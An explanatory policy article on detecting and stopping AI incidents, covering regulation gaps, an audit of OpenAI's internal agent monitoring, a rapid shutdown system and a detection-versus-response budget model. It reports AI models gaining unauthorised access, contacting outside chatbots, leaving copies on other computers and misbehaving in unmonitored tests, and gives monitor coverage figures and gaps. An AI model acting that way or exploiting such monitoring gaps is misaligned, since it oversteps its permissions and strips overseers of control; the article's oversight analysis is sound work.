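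Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems, for example with a stop button. But the Act uses "high-risk" for particular uses, such as screening job applicants, so the rule does not cover a model that a developer is testing internally.

Several of the worst incidents began with models that companies were using internally. Booth notes that no law governs the security of such models. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an internal version of Mythos had gained unauthorised access. The company found out when the model emailed a researcher who was out at lunch.

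Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The three are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would have done little about the main model in the July attack, because OpenAI had not released it. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have questioned the restart on 7 July,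 and liability would give companies a reason to pay for both detection and response. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

Blocking a model is a form of response that gives the government some of the authority it now lacks, but it still depends on the company's ability to find and stop every copy. The experts in London wanted developers to demonstrate their response capacity before deploying a high-risk system. A regulator could, for instance, test this by naming a model without warning and timing how long the company takes to stop it everywhere. One obstacle, according to The Future Society, is that the government institutes with the most technical expertise in AI have no enforcement powers, while the regulators with those powers often lack the expertise.

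### How far monitoring reaches, and how fast a company can stop

Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing how it monitored its internal agents as of 21 July 2026. They had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen staff (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The monitors could review 75–94% of the activity of agents running on OpenAI's strongest models, and 99.2% for its internal coding agents (Constantin, 2026, *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system*). The monitors did not yet cover reinforcement learning.

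The researchers found several gaps and weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but neither group has checked the fixes. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

These figures measure how much activity the monitors cover, which is only part of detection. If a monitor catches 90% of the incidents in the activity it covers, then at 75–94% coverage it catches 68–85% of all incidents. This assumes that incidents are equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, but in July they were concentrated in tests that nobody was monitoring.

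OpenAI has also built a faster way to stop its models. Its *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on the company's research computers. It can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models stop, which is how Gruetzemacher thinks a circuit breaker should work. The system should also help with the problem of 29 July, when staff found a checkpoint they had overlooked. It can't reach copies or programs that an agent has left on someone else's computers.

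One incident suggests that deciding to stop an AI agent may now take longer than shutting it down. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. Detection took about 9% of the total time. If the reviewers spent most of the remaining time working out what the agent was doing, a faster off switch would have saved very little. OpenAI's new rule of pausing after 30 minutes could have saved about two hours.

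This is the clearest published example of fast detection followed by a slow response, but it is only one case. OpenAI chose to make it public, and the company's reporting scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, is voluntary.

### Whether detection gets more of the effort

There is no reliable count of how AI safety work is divided among prevention, detection and response. Gruetzemacher's claim that research is almost entirely about alignment and prevention is a judgement about the literature, as was a similar remark by O'Brien and colleagues in 2023. Both are about the neglect of response compared with prevention or pre-release assessment, and neither shows that detection gets too much effort.

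Counting papers or recommendations would require deciding which stage each belongs to, and labels can mislead. Somani and colleagues make 12 recommendations, with three under detection, four under escalation, and five under containment and mitigation. Two of those last five are about containment itself. The other three are about alignment, protecting model weights and building a culture of safety, which are mostly prevention, so the labels make the emphasis on response look greater than it is.

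The space a subject gets in one company overview is also a poor measure of the work behind it. The summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, and the document puts incident response and disclosure under a single heading, but OpenAI described Control Room in detail the same month.

Spending would be a better measure, but the available figures cover only detection. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports OpenAI's estimate that its continuous monitoring will add about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. There is no comparable figure for response, and a response budget would leave out much of the burden of responding anyway. The main burden was delay when Anthropic froze its training environments for a month and OpenAI held back its largest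 training run.

Even an exact count would not prove that detection is "overweight", since that implies that some of the money would do more good elsewhere. Suppose a company spends x on detection and y on response out of a fixed budget. As before, d is the share of incidents it detects in time and r the share of those it contains. Suppose also that d grows in proportion to xᵃ and r in proportion to yᵇ, where a and b describe how strongly each responds to money. The company stops the most incidents when

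x/y = a/b.

If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, doubling the spending on detection raises d by 32%, while doubling the spending on response raises r by only 7%. The company should then spend four times as much on detection as on response, even if it contains few of the incidents it finds. That split would be wrong if a and b were equal. The formula breaks down as d or r approaches 100%, because further spending then achieves little. Nobody has measured a or b for an AI company.

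Some of the most useful changes to response would barely show up in spending figures. A rule that lets a night engineer stop an agent costs almost nothing to write, though it may lead to more interrupted work. A company could estimate the rule's value by running the same drill with and without it and comparing how long the agents keep running.
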